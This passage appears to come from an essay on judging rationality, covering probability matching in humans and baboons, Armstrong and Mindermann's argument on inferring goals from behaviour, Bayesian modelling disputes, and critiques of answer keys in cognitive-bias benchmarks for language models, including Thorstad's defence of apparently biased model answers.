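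Lo and colleagues tested whether people carry such a disposition into a game where they play alone. They recruited 82 volunteers at MIT, who each guessed 200 times whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear. One picture had a 70% chance on every trial. A correct guess always earned two virtual dollars, worth 5 cents each. A wrong guess earned nothing for some participants and one virtual dollar for the others. Someone trying to earn the most money should choose the likelier picture every time in both versions. If the payoffs were offspring, the model would predict matching when a wrong guess earns nothing, but maximising when it earns one, because a wrong choice would then no longer threaten extinction.

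They excluded everyone's first 50 trials and seven people who seemed not to be paying attention, and found a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.022, one-sided). With controls for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of choosing the likelier picture were about 1.5 times as high when wrong guesses still paid something. Ordinary incentives can't easily explain this, because guessing correctly made twice as much difference to earnings in the other version, where people chose the likelier picture less often.

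Larger stakes per guess may also give people more reason to look for a pattern, and some results suggest they did. Of all participants, 44% said they had found a pattern in the random sequence, and these people chose the likelier picture less often. The effect of the payoffs appeared only among participants who reported having a strategy. About half of the participants also made choices that depended on their own earlier ones, whereas in the model, each individual chooses at random with a fixed probability. With 75 participants and payments of around $20, the experiment gives modest support to the shared-risk account and does not rule out pattern search.

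Saldana and colleagues also object that it is unclear how such selection would affect choices in prediction tasks, which generally offer no unpopular option with a very large payoff for the population. They add that the account doesn't explain why children and other primates maximise more than adult humans do.

### Choosing alone

Baboons also live and feed in groups, so they should show matching if group living had made it a default for primates. Saldana and colleagues found that they don't. When a wrong choice meant no food, every baboon was maximising in the final block, whether it chose between two shapes or three. The researchers then changed the rules so that a wrong choice only delayed the food. Most of the baboons stopped maximising and tended to pick the same place on the screen, whatever shape was there. They seem to maximise only when it is worth the effort.

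Humans did not match by default either. In the last 60 trials of the 240-trial task with two shapes, 5 of 20 people maximised, 6 over-matched and the other 9 matched or chose at random. With three shapes, of which one won 70% of the time and the others 15% each, 12 of 20 maximised and only one matched. Doubling the number of trials did not change either pattern much.

Competition does not easily explain the effect of a third shape. Ten foragers facing patches worth 7, 1.5 and 1.5 would still need to spread out, so a habit formed in groups should carry over to three options. Pattern search explains the effect better, as Saldana and colleagues argue, because a sequence with three possible outcomes is harder to remember and allows many more patterns, so people give up looking sooner. This counts against the claim that people match when alone because their ancestors had rivals, but not against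 the finding that they match when an actual opponent makes it worthwhile.

Even if the claim were true, it would not follow that someone who knows they are alone has chosen well. A small doubt about whether the odds are fixed can justify some checking, but a small doubt about being alone does not justify pressing the right button. With a prize of 10 units, pressing right instead of left loses a lone player 4 units on average. If there are nine hidden rivals who all press left, it gains 2.3. Pressing right is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a crowd exceeds 63%. If the rivals have already spread out as the equilibrium requires, pressing right gains nothing, so no amount of doubt about being alone justifies it.

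Several experiments leave hardly any room for such doubts. Rubinstein (2002) asked two undergraduate classes to make five guesses among four colours, with a prize for each correct guess that did not depend on what anyone else guessed. Only 42% of one class and 38% of the other chose the most likely colour all five times, and about 30% of the students spread their guesses roughly in proportion to the odds. Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012), in *Probability matching in risky choice*, report that people still match even when they know enough to identify the better strategy before their first choice. People maximise more often when both strategies are equally easy to think of, which suggests that many people match because maximising did not occur to them.

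Matchers often agree that they have made a mistake. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009) reports that many of them rate maximising as superior once someone describes it, even though they had matched for real money in a task with no pattern to find. The matchers also scored lower than maximisers on a test of how readily they question an intuitive answer. In *Maximizing as satisficing* (Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell), small groups who could discuss their predictions for a die with known colours almost stopped matching, even when many members had started with other ideas.

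Always pressing one button is about the easiest policy there is, and one of the MIT volunteers who did this gave saving thought and time as a reason. A matcher could still say that resisting an old habit takes effort, but that might excuse only a few lapses, not sustained matching.

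## Deciding which environment an agent should be judged by

Every defence so far has replaced the environment behind the benchmark with a different one. The matcher at the 70/30 buttons earns less than the benchmark, so a defender points to a world where the odds drift, a rival copies the matcher's choices, or one bad season kills everyone who made the same choice. A defender who already knows what the agent did and may pick any world can almost always find one where that behaviour is rational. But a defence that would have been available whatever the agent did gives us no information about the agent. This objection applies more widely than the charge of Panglossianism, because it covers even defenders who believe that people make mistakes.

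### When the goal is open

The objection is easiest to prove if the defender may also choose the agent's goal. Suppose an agent always presses the right-hand button and earns 0.30 per trial. If its goal is to press the right-hand button, it succeeds every time. Likewise, any behaviour is perfectly rational if the goal assigns a value of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

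In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider computer programs that try to work out what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a full list of what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover both R and p.

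Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, since p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. No behaviour therefore rules out any goal. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. At least four descriptions fit the agent that always presses right:

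- It wants rewards and plans badly.
- It wants to press right and plans perfectly.
- It wants to avoid pressing right and always does the opposite of what it wants.
- It wants nothing and presses right by reflex.

Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The last three descriptions come close to this minimum, because each needs only π and a few extra instructions. A realistic description of a person probably needs far more, because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than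 for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the silly descriptions. It also can't separate a goal from its opposite, since reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the part about realistic descriptions is an argument, not a proof. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People constantly judge one another's rationality and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

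In one of their examples, a poker player named Alice has a very strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and be judging her hand by the odds. Or she may want to lose to her opponent, Bob, to flatter him, and be judging from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call is rational in both cases, even though the goals are opposites. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

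### What a fixed goal rules out

Researchers can often establish an agent's goal on other grounds. Participants who sign up for a paid experiment mostly want the money, and the owner of a software agent can specify what it is for. If the goal is to get as much money as possible, an agent that takes a sure 5 over a sure 10 has made a mistake. If taking the 10 would make the agent lose something later, as taking the snail meant missing several berries in the foraging example, then the choice was not between a sure 5 and a sure 10. But if the two amounts are the full consequences and the agent knows it, neither drifting odds nor hidden rivals can make 5 the better choice.

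A fixed goal rules out much less behavior when the consequences are uncertain. For each of the 2²⁴⁰ possible sequences of 240 button presses, there is a possible world in which every press wins, because the winning button on each trial happens to be the one the agent pressed. The goal of winning rewards therefore does not exclude any sequence of presses.

The outcomes rule out some of these worlds. A probability matcher who won on 58% of trials, for example, was not in the world where every press wins. Anyone defending the agent as rational has to propose a world that could have produced the outcomes the agent saw. That world should also have few adjustable assumptions, because one with a separate assumption for each press can't be used to predict the next press. If the only adjustable number is the chance per trial that the odds swap, a researcher can estimate it from the first half of a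 session and use it to predict choices in the second half.

### Just-so stories

Psychologists have had this argument over Bayesian models of the mind. These models calculate what an ideal reasoner would do given its prior beliefs, the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, and the value of each outcome. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argue that researchers adjust all three after seeing the data, and so could have described almost any result as close to optimal.

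Penalty kicks in football show how this can happen with an agent's goals. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Kickers score most often by aiming for the upper corners, but they usually shoot low. Researchers concluded that both are choosing optimally, because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding after standing still, and a kicker feels worse about missing the net than about having the shot saved. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers want to stop the ball going in.

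In other cases, researchers change the environment they assume. Moving objects tend to look slower when contrast is low, as in fog. One model explained this with the assumption that most things move slowly, though its designers said they had no direct evidence for it. When other researchers found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast, defenders of the model answered that it could fit such a result with a different assumption about how common high speeds are.

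A well-known reasoning task raises the same difficulty. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Only the A and the 7 could reveal an exception, but people often choose the 2 and rarely the 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that turning over the A and the 2 is the most informative choice if As and 2s are rare. Yet their model fits the results of 65 experiments on related inferences only on the assumption that the corresponding events are fairly common. They replied that people take the rule as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the others. That may be right, but they proposed it to explain behaviour that had already been observed.

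*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers also choose which tasks to model, so a string of successes may partly reflect that choice. As a remedy, Bowers and Davis propose basing a model's assumptions on the problem, the environment and independent facts about the organism, not on the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the problem, so every Bayesian model is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. They argue that particular models can fail tests even though the general framework can't, which is also true of natural selection and every other scientific framework, and that ad hoc changes can rescue any hypothesis. They add that researchers who want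 to claim that people are optimal fix the assumptions independently. In one study, people predicted how long a man would live given his current age. The researchers took the distribution of life spans from real data, and the predictions often matched the best possible ones.

This answers the charge of circularity for that study, but it doesn't establish how people made their predictions. Bowers and Davis note that a much cruder model, which based each prediction on two remembered cases, fitted the original results equally well, although the Bayesian model did better in later experiments. Their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), makes the more general point that a different set of assumptions might well fit the data too. They give the example of a paper that called probability matching nearly optimal for people looking for patterns, without testing a non-optimal mechanism.

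Such a mechanism is easy to find for the 70/30 buttons. Suppose a player repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. Exactly one button wins on each trial, so this player always presses the button that won last time. Left wins 70% of the time, so the player presses left 70% of the time, without searching for patterns or holding any beliefs about the world. Griffiths and colleagues favour another explanation, in which people imagine a single outcome, drawn according to its probability, and choose that. This also gives 70%. Because both explanations predict the same overall proportion, distinguishing them requires looking at the order of the choices. The last outcome determines the next choice under the win-stay rule, but has no effect on people who imagine outcomes once their estimate of the odds has settled.

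On the imagined-outcome account, people who imagine three outcomes and go with the majority choose left 78% of the time and earn 0.614 per trial, compared with 0.58 for imagining one. This gain may be too small to justify the effort, but the account predicts that people will make the effort more often when a correct answer is worth more. The MIT experiment with pictures of film stars found the reverse. The account also doesn't easily explain why someone who knows that left is better would imagine outcomes on every trial instead of deciding once and continuing to press left.

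Bowers and Davis are right that a good fit means little if the modeller chose the assumptions to produce it. But this is a problem with how researchers arrive at a defence of the agent, and they can avoid it by finding out about the environment before they choose their assumptions.

### Wrong norm, misplaced rule or plain failure

Even when researchers know the environment, an agent's departure from the norm can have three explanations. The norm may be wrong because it was computed for an environment the agent was not in. The agent may be following a rule that works well in a different environment. Or the agent may simply be failing, and would do badly in every environment anyone has reason to consider.

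Behavioural ecologists distinguish two reasons why an animal may seem irrational. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, say that a rule may perform well where it evolved but very badly in a new setting such as the laboratory. They also say that researchers may be wrong about what is optimal because the setting they analysed was too simple. Both explanations concern the environment, but only the second means that the animal did not choose badly in the experiment.

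Two studies of starlings illustrate the difference. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) examines a rule of consistent choice, under which a preference between two options should not depend on whether a worse, third option is available. The birds chose between a larger portion of food after a longer wait and a smaller portion after a shorter one. During training, they also encountered one of two inferior options, and their preference between the original two seemed to depend on which inferior option they had encountered.

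But one of the inferior options also supplied more food over the session, so the birds that met it were less hungry. When the researchers removed the inferior options and used extra food to reproduce the difference in intake, the preference still shifted, with less well-fed birds more inclined towards the larger portion. When they kept the inferior options but used extra food to cancel the difference, they detected no shift. The tests with inferior options had only six birds in each group, so they could have missed a slight effect. Even so, the evidence favours the view that the birds were judged by the wrong norm, because the rule of consistency applies to choosers in the same state, and the training had left the birds in different states.

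The starlings that gave up food for information they couldn't use are a case of a misplaced rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the information saves time in the wild, but whether the preference gets the bird more food there depends on how long it has to search between chases. Suppose the average search takes s seconds and a full chase takes 10 seconds. If the bird catches the informative prey 20% of the time and gives up the other chases at once, it spends an average of s + 2 seconds per attempt and catches 0.2/(s + 2) prey per second. If it catches the other prey 50% of the time and never knows when to give up, it catches 0.5/(s + 10) per second. The informative prey is better only if s is less than about 3.3 seconds. (Time spent eating the catch doesn't change this figure.) Vasconcelos and colleagues predict a preference for information at every probability above zero because they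 assume that the birds ignore search time when choosing between two options. A bird that ignored search time where prey are scarce would lose food even in the wild.

Suppose, though, that searches are short and the preference does get starlings more food in the wild. That would explain why they have it, but a caged starling still gets less food than it could. A rule's success in one environment doesn't make up for its losses in another unless the agent can't tell the two apart. Say that a rule gains 1 unit per choice in the field and loses 3 per choice in the laboratory, compared with the best alternative. An agent that can't distinguish them should follow the rule if it makes more than 75% of its choices in the field. It can then be defended on the grounds that it lacked the information to do better, but that defence no longer holds once it can recognise the laboratory.

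The original environment may also have rewarded something the agent doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the proposal that many biases are optimal, given limited computing, for some set of ancestral environments. They think the proposal would be extremely hard to carry out in practice, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, when the two differ. The fact that a rule once produced the most grandchildren is no reason to think it is the right rule for a person who came to a laboratory to earn $20.

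A plain failure is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can list every environment. An agent that always presses whichever button has won less often so far soon settles on the right-hand button when the odds are fixed, and earns 0.30 per trial. It also does badly when the odds drift slowly, because past results still help predict the next one. It does badly against the copying rival too, where always pressing right earns 0.15. Someone could defend the agent by inventing an environment in which a button that has lost often is due to win. Without evidence for that environment, it is sensible to conclude that the agent is choosing badly, though new evidence could overturn that conclusion.

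### Four questions for a defence

Anyone who defends an agent by pointing to a different environment should be able to answer four questions:

1. Is there evidence for the environment that doesn't come from the behaviour itself?
2. Does a calculation show that the behaviour pays in that environment?
3. Did the agent have reason to believe that it was there?
4. Does the behaviour change when someone changes the environment, or describes it differently?

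Suppose a software agent uses an online tool to convert invoices between currencies. It has used the tool fifty times and checked every answer against a bank's published rate, and all fifty were right. It still checks every answer. A check takes one minute, and an uncaught error takes someone 40 minutes to fix. If the tool has a fixed and negligible error rate, the agent is wasting its time, but its defender says that the tool might break.

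**Evidence for the environment.** The defender can't use the agent's repeated checking as evidence that the tool is unreliable, but could use a log published by the tool's maker. Suppose the log records three faulty updates in the last 3,000 conversions, each of which made every answer wrong until somebody noticed. This puts the chance of a breakdown at about 0.001 per use, an estimate that doesn't depend on whether the agent checked anything.

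**The calculation.** Suppose the agent checks every kth answer. Checking then costs 1/k minutes per use. If the tool breaks somewhere in a run of k uses, an average of (k − 1)/2 wrong answers get through before the next check. With a breakdown rate h, the total cost per use is about

1/k + 40h(k − 1)/2 minutes.

This is lowest when k is close to √(2/(40h)), which is about 7 for h = 0.001. Checking every seventh answer loses an average of 0.26 minutes per use, while checking every answer loses a full minute. Checking only every fiftieth answer also loses about a minute, because so many wrong figures get through. Given the log, regular checks are therefore justified long after the fiftieth success, but at about a seventh of the agent's actual rate. Checking every answer would be worthwhile only if the tool broke more than once in 40 uses.

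The agent may not have seen the log, so it may have had reason to believe that the tool breaks more often than the log shows. Suppose it began by giving equal odds to the log's figure and to a tool that breaks once in ten uses. Such a tool would get through fifty uses without breaking only 0.5% of the time, so after fifty successes the agent should have almost dismissed that possibility. If the alternative were instead a tool that breaks once in 40 uses, its probability would fall only from 50% to 23%, and the agent should check about every third answer. The agent's own experience can therefore justify more checking than the log does, but not a check every time. A message from the maker that an update is due this afternoon would be a much better reason for extra checking.

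**Changing the environment.** The owner could tell the agent, truthfully, that the maker will not update the tool again. An agent that checks because the tool might break should then almost stop checking. Under the formula, the best interval between checks halves if breakdowns become four times as common, and doubles if a check takes four minutes instead of one. An agent that adjusts in roughly these ways is responding to its situation, even if it checks somewhat too often. One that checks every answer under all of these conditions has a fixed habit. It may have picked up the habit from working with unreliable tools, in which case the habit is a misplaced rule.

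The answers can justify part of an agent's behaviour without justifying all of it. Here, the norm that required the agent to stop checking was wrong, but the agent is also making a mistake that wastes about 44 seconds per invoice. We can use the questions about evidence and calculation to determine whether the norm was wrong, and the question about belief to determine whether the agent could have known better. The experiment is most useful when the agent can't report its reasons or its reports are unreliable. It is also the best safeguard against explanations invented to fit the result, because the defender has to predict the result before seeing it.

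People are more willing to accept a medical treatment with an 80% survival rate than one with a 20% mortality rate, though the two figures mean the same thing. One defence of this preference, which Bowers and Davis discuss, is that doctors describe a treatment positively when they favour it, so the wording carries advice. Before accepting this defence, we would want records of how doctors describe treatments they do and do not recommend, and evidence on whether the effect disappears when patients learn that a coin toss decided the wording. If it persists, patients may be choosing out of a habit of listening for advice, which doesn't justify the choice when they know the wording carries none.

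### How charitable to be towards an AI system

Anyone who asks the four questions assumes that it makes sense to look for an agent's reasons. Anthropologists could not always be sure of this when they met customs that seemed irrational. Philosophers often use the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that people are mostly reasonable and looks for beliefs and aims that would make sense of what they do. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. An interpreter can't start without this assumption, but one who never gives it up will find reasons for any behavior.

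Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this problem with the puzzle of how language models can be impressive and still behave in apparently irrational ways. They argue for borrowing the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed to study other cultures. They think these approaches help us understand language models and recognise when it is right to call behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

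The currency agent can illustrate a non-rational explanation. Suppose its owner finds that it checks every answer when the word "verify" appears in its instructions, even in a client's name, and never checks otherwise. The reliability of the tool, the time a check takes and the cost of an error make no difference. The word alone then predicts what the agent will do. An interpreter could also credit the agent with a belief that clients with such names send riskier invoices, but that would add nothing to the prediction, so there is no reason left to look for an environment in which the checking would be wise.

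## What bias tests for language models take for granted

Much of the evidence that language models are irrational comes from tests in which a model reads a scenario of a few sentences and picks an answer, which researchers compare with an answer key. A scenario that short leaves most of the environment unspecified, so whoever writes the key has to make assumptions about the rest, usually without stating them.

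### How the tests work

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) starts from economic theory. It lists 64 elements of rational choice, from addition to Nash equilibrium, and tests 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, each of which has exactly one correct answer. The model also scored highest of the 14 tested, but did no better than guessing on the hardest material.

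In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed questionnaires, puzzles and games from research on people and converted the results to scores between 0 and 1. Their idea of rationality is broad enough that a model gains marks for reporting that it often examines its feelings and loses them for probability matching in dice and card-guessing problems.

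Other researchers compare a model's answers to two versions of a scenario. In Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, one version often contains an extra element meant to trigger a bias. The usual score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so it is zero if the addition changes nothing. They wrote tests for 30 biases and set them in 200 management scenarios, producing 30,000 cases. Each bias appeared in at least some of the 20 models. As a check, they scored a program that answered at random. Its scores averaged almost zero, but their average size, ignoring the sign, was 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the language models. The average size of the scores therefore can't separate bias from noise.

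The largest of these studies is Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), *The Bias is in the Details*, which covers eight biases, 45 models and more than 2.8 million responses. Working with psychologists, the researchers wrote 220 scenario templates, filled in each one in 25 ways, and presented every result at five levels of detail. The models answered in free text, and a program searched each reply for the possible answers and for approving or disapproving words near them. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The researchers classified answers as biased or unbiased "independent of the correctness of the answer", so these figures are not error rates. Only biased replies count against a model, so an irrelevant reply counts in its favour.

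In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four existing data sets, including the one by Malberg and colleagues, to test three models. When a model compared two items, reversing their order changed its choice in 30% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance.

Newer models have overtaken nearly all of those tested, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The answer keys matter for longer because researchers reuse them.

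### Three marked answers

One STEER question is about a half-finished software project. A competitor releases a rival product, the revenue forecast falls, and the company must either pay the remaining cost or abandon the project. The question has blanks for the amounts. Suppose the company has spent $6 million, needs $5 million more to finish, and now expects $4 million in revenue instead of $10 million. The correct answer is to abandon the project, since finishing it would lose another $1 million.

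That answer assumes that the new forecast already allows for anything the competitor might do next, that the finished software would bring in only this revenue, and that abandoning it has no further consequences. Raman and colleagues classify the question as a decision in a single-agent environment, even though a competitor caused the problem. If the $4 million applies only while the rival product is on sale, and there is a 30% chance that the competitor withdraws it and revenue returns to $10 million, the finished software is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = $5.8 million, so finishing it makes sense. A model's choice to finish may reflect the $6 million already spent, which would be a mistake, or the chance that the competitor withdraws its product. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing only the $6 million, because past spending has no bearing on what the competitor will do.

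The test for availability bias in the study by Malberg and colleagues asks a model how likely some outcome is, in two versions. The second version adds a recent example of that outcome, and any increase in the estimate counts towards the bias score. The test therefore treats an unchanged estimate as correct, which is right only in an environment where one more case adds no information. That is nearly true if the probability is fixed and thousands of earlier cases have established it. But if a manager knows of ten earlier product launches, three of which ran late, one more late launch should raise the estimate from 3/10 to 4/11, or about 36%. The test offers answers in steps of ten percentage points, so the nearest answer rises from 30% to 40%. That gives a bias score of (40 − 30)/40 = 0.25, which is higher than GPT-4o's average of 0.13 on this test.

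The new example deserves this weight only if the manager would have been just as likely to hear about an on-time launch. If someone picked the example because it was late, it is weak evidence of how often launches are late. The scenario would have to include the example's source. This test penalises learning from past cases, yet the same set includes a planning fallacy test that counts a model as biased if it adjusts its estimate too little after hearing that similar projects have overrun.

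In one test item from Knipper and colleagues, a language model is told that one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. The model is then asked which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in the shirt as representativeness bias because they assume that both people are equally likely to be the therapist. That is true only where clothes and jobs are unrelated. If overalls are only five times as common among electricians as among therapists, and shirts are equally common in both jobs, the odds are 5 to 1 that the person in the shirt is the therapist.

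In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the engineers and lawyers, people relied on a description and neglected the proportions of engineers and lawyers. This item has one person in each job, so there are no unequal proportions to neglect, and the answer key requires the model to ignore the only evidence it has. Fairness may be a good reason to want this, since an employer shouldn't guess people's abilities from their clothes, and a developer may want a model that declines to stereotype. But the item is supposed to measure errors of judgment.

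### Keys that assume a goal

Some answer keys depend on the agent's goal more than on its environment. Another item from Knipper and colleagues offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the sure coins counts as biased because the gamble averages 150 coins (0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50). But the sure coins are better for someone who has no other money and must pay a debt of 100 coins today. Raman and colleagues also assume that extra money is worth the same to an agent however much it already has. They explain that they chose this assumption as a simple reference point and don't believe it gives the right answer in every circumstance.

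The loss-aversion test by Malberg and colleagues has a more basic problem. It offers a sure gain of *a*, or an even chance of winning λ*a* or losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2. They describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but its average is (λ − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds *a* only if λ is greater than 3. At λ = 2.5, the gamble averages 0.75*a*, so a model that consistently takes the sure gain earns more and still counts as loss-averse. The answer key is therefore wrong even if the agent only wants the highest average and the environment is exactly as the test describes.

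### Do larger models agree with the key?

Stanovich and West argued that if the most able people tend to give the textbook answer, it is probably the right answer to the question as written. The same reasoning can be tried on models. Knipper and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows the share of unbiased answers.

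| Parameters (billions) | Availability | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 72 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Larger models match the answer key much more often than smaller ones on availability items. A typical item describes a friend's story about an emergency landing and asks whether flying or driving is safer, a question with a factual answer regardless of the story. On representativeness items, the largest model matches the key no more often than the smallest. One would expect this pattern if the availability key is mostly right and matching the representativeness key often requires ignoring real evidence.

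It is only one family of models, though, and o4-mini reached 0.72 on representativeness. Developers may also train some models to avoid stereotypes, which would raise their scores without showing that the answer key is accurate. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size or general ability and its overall bias. Their smallest Llama model had one of the lowest bias scores, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of cases.

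### Thorstad's defence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed case that researchers are too quick to find bias in language models. The argument of his *Cognitive bias in large language models* has roughly this form:

1. A language model shows a cognitive bias if it does something that would be a bias in a person.
2. Some answers that look biased in people are reasonable responses to the task or to relevant information.
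3. The same defence is at least as plausible when a model gives those answers.
4. So those answers don't establish that the model is biased.

The first premise lets Thorstad avoid the question of whether norms of rationality apply to language models. It suits tests copied from human psychology, since anyone who thinks that quite different norms apply to models has little reason to give them these tests. The other two premises need evidence in each case, and he offers three case studies.

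**Choosing cards.** In the card task described earlier, the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other, and the logical choice is to turn over the A and the 7. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of this task to Chinchilla, a language model. Chinchilla made the logical choice at most about half the time in any version, and at most 20% of the time in many. Like people, it often turned over the card corresponding to the 2.

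Thorstad's defence is the one that Oaksford and Chater gave for people. Suppose someone is equally unsure whether the rule holds or whether letters and numbers are unrelated, and wants to turn over the card that will reduce this uncertainty most. If 10% of cards have an A and 20% have a 2, then half of the 2s have an A behind them if the rule holds, and 10% do if it doesn't. Uncertainty about an event with probability *x* is

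H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The 2 therefore has an A on its other side with probability 0.3 overall, and turning it over reduces uncertainty by H(0.3) − [H(0.5) + H(0.1)]/2, or 0.15 on a scale where 1 would settle the question. The same calculation gives the following values for the other cards, and for a world where the two symbols are common.

| Card | 10% have an A, 20% have a 2 | 50% have an A, 60% have a 2 |
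|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.12 |

When the symbols are rare, the A and the 2 are the best cards to turn over. When they are common, the 7 and the A are best, and the 2 is the worst of the four.

All of this assumes that the four cards are a sample from a larger set. If the rule is only about the cards on the table, nothing on the back of the 2 can break it, and turning that card over is useless however rare the symbols are. Peter Wason, who devised the task, asked people to find out whether the experimenter was lying about the rule, and the rule in that request most naturally refers to the cards in front of them. So the dispute is partly about which environment the instructions describe.

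People's choices of card change when researchers change how common the symbols are, which is some evidence for the second premise in this case. Thorstad reports no such result for Chinchilla, and without one the third premise is weak. He points out that models can handle complicated probability calculations that may be too hard for people, but this doesn't show that Chinchilla made any. He also notes that its choices moved substantially towards the logical ones after five rounds of training that rewarded them. This shows that the model could learn the logical task, but it doesn't show that the model had been solving a probabilistic one before. Varying the rarity of the symbols would be a better test, because the defence predicts that the model will switch from the 2 to the 7.

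**Classifying drug interactions.** Thorstad's second case is much stronger. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 on descriptions of pairs of drugs, each with one of five labels. Four labels named kinds of interaction, and the fifth, "negative", meant there was none. In the data set, 85.2% of cases were negative. They then replaced the medical terms in the descriptions with "N/A" and asked the model to classify the altered descriptions. They reasoned that an unbiased model, having no relevant information, should use each label 20% of the time, so they measured availability bias as the distance from 20%.

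The model had some basis for guessing, since it had learned that most cases were negative. If the blanked-out descriptions come from the same mix of cases, a model that guesses uniformly is right 20% of the time, while one that always answers "negative" is right 85.2% of the time but gets the highest possible bias score. A model that guessed each label as often as it occurs would be right only about 74% of the time, for the same reason that matching does worse than maximising at the 70/30 buttons.

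Because every score for the negative label is above 20, the share of negative answers must be 20% plus the score.

| Training examples | Bias score | Share of "negative" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% |

Thorstad concludes that the model relied too little on what it had learned, if anything. That fits the last row, where it answered "negative" less often than would have maximized its accuracy. The effect peaked at 100 examples, so his description of it as growing with the amount of training is not quite right. He also makes a good argument against the uniform standard. If the researchers had merged the four kinds of interaction into one label, the share of negative answers that counts as unbiased would have risen from 20% to 50%, even though the drugs were the same.

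His defence shows that the uniform norm was wrong, but not that "negative" is the right answer in a hospital. A missed interaction can do far more harm than a false alarm, and if it does more than about six times as much (0.852/0.148 = 5.8), a system with no other information should flag an interaction every time. Interactions may also be more or less common among the drugs that doctors ask about than in the training texts.

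**Misleading code.** In the third case, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt gave programming problems to two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen. Each problem had a description of what a function should do and several example inputs with their correct outputs. Before each problem, the researchers put a faulty attempt at the same function. The attempt began with up to eight lines of a correct solution and continued with wrong lines, such as ones that printed a value instead of returning it. The models solved fewer problems and often copied some of the wrong lines, which Jones and Steinhardt called an anchoring effect.

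Thorstad replies that being influenced by an anchor is a mistake only if the anchor is irrelevant or gets more weight than it deserves. Buyers are right to let a house's asking price affect what they will pay, because it carries information. The faulty code closely resembled a correct solution, and the models had learned mainly from helpful prompts, which gave them little reason to expect misleading ones. He argues that the models could reasonably treat the code as relevant by default, and that nobody showed they gave it too much weight.

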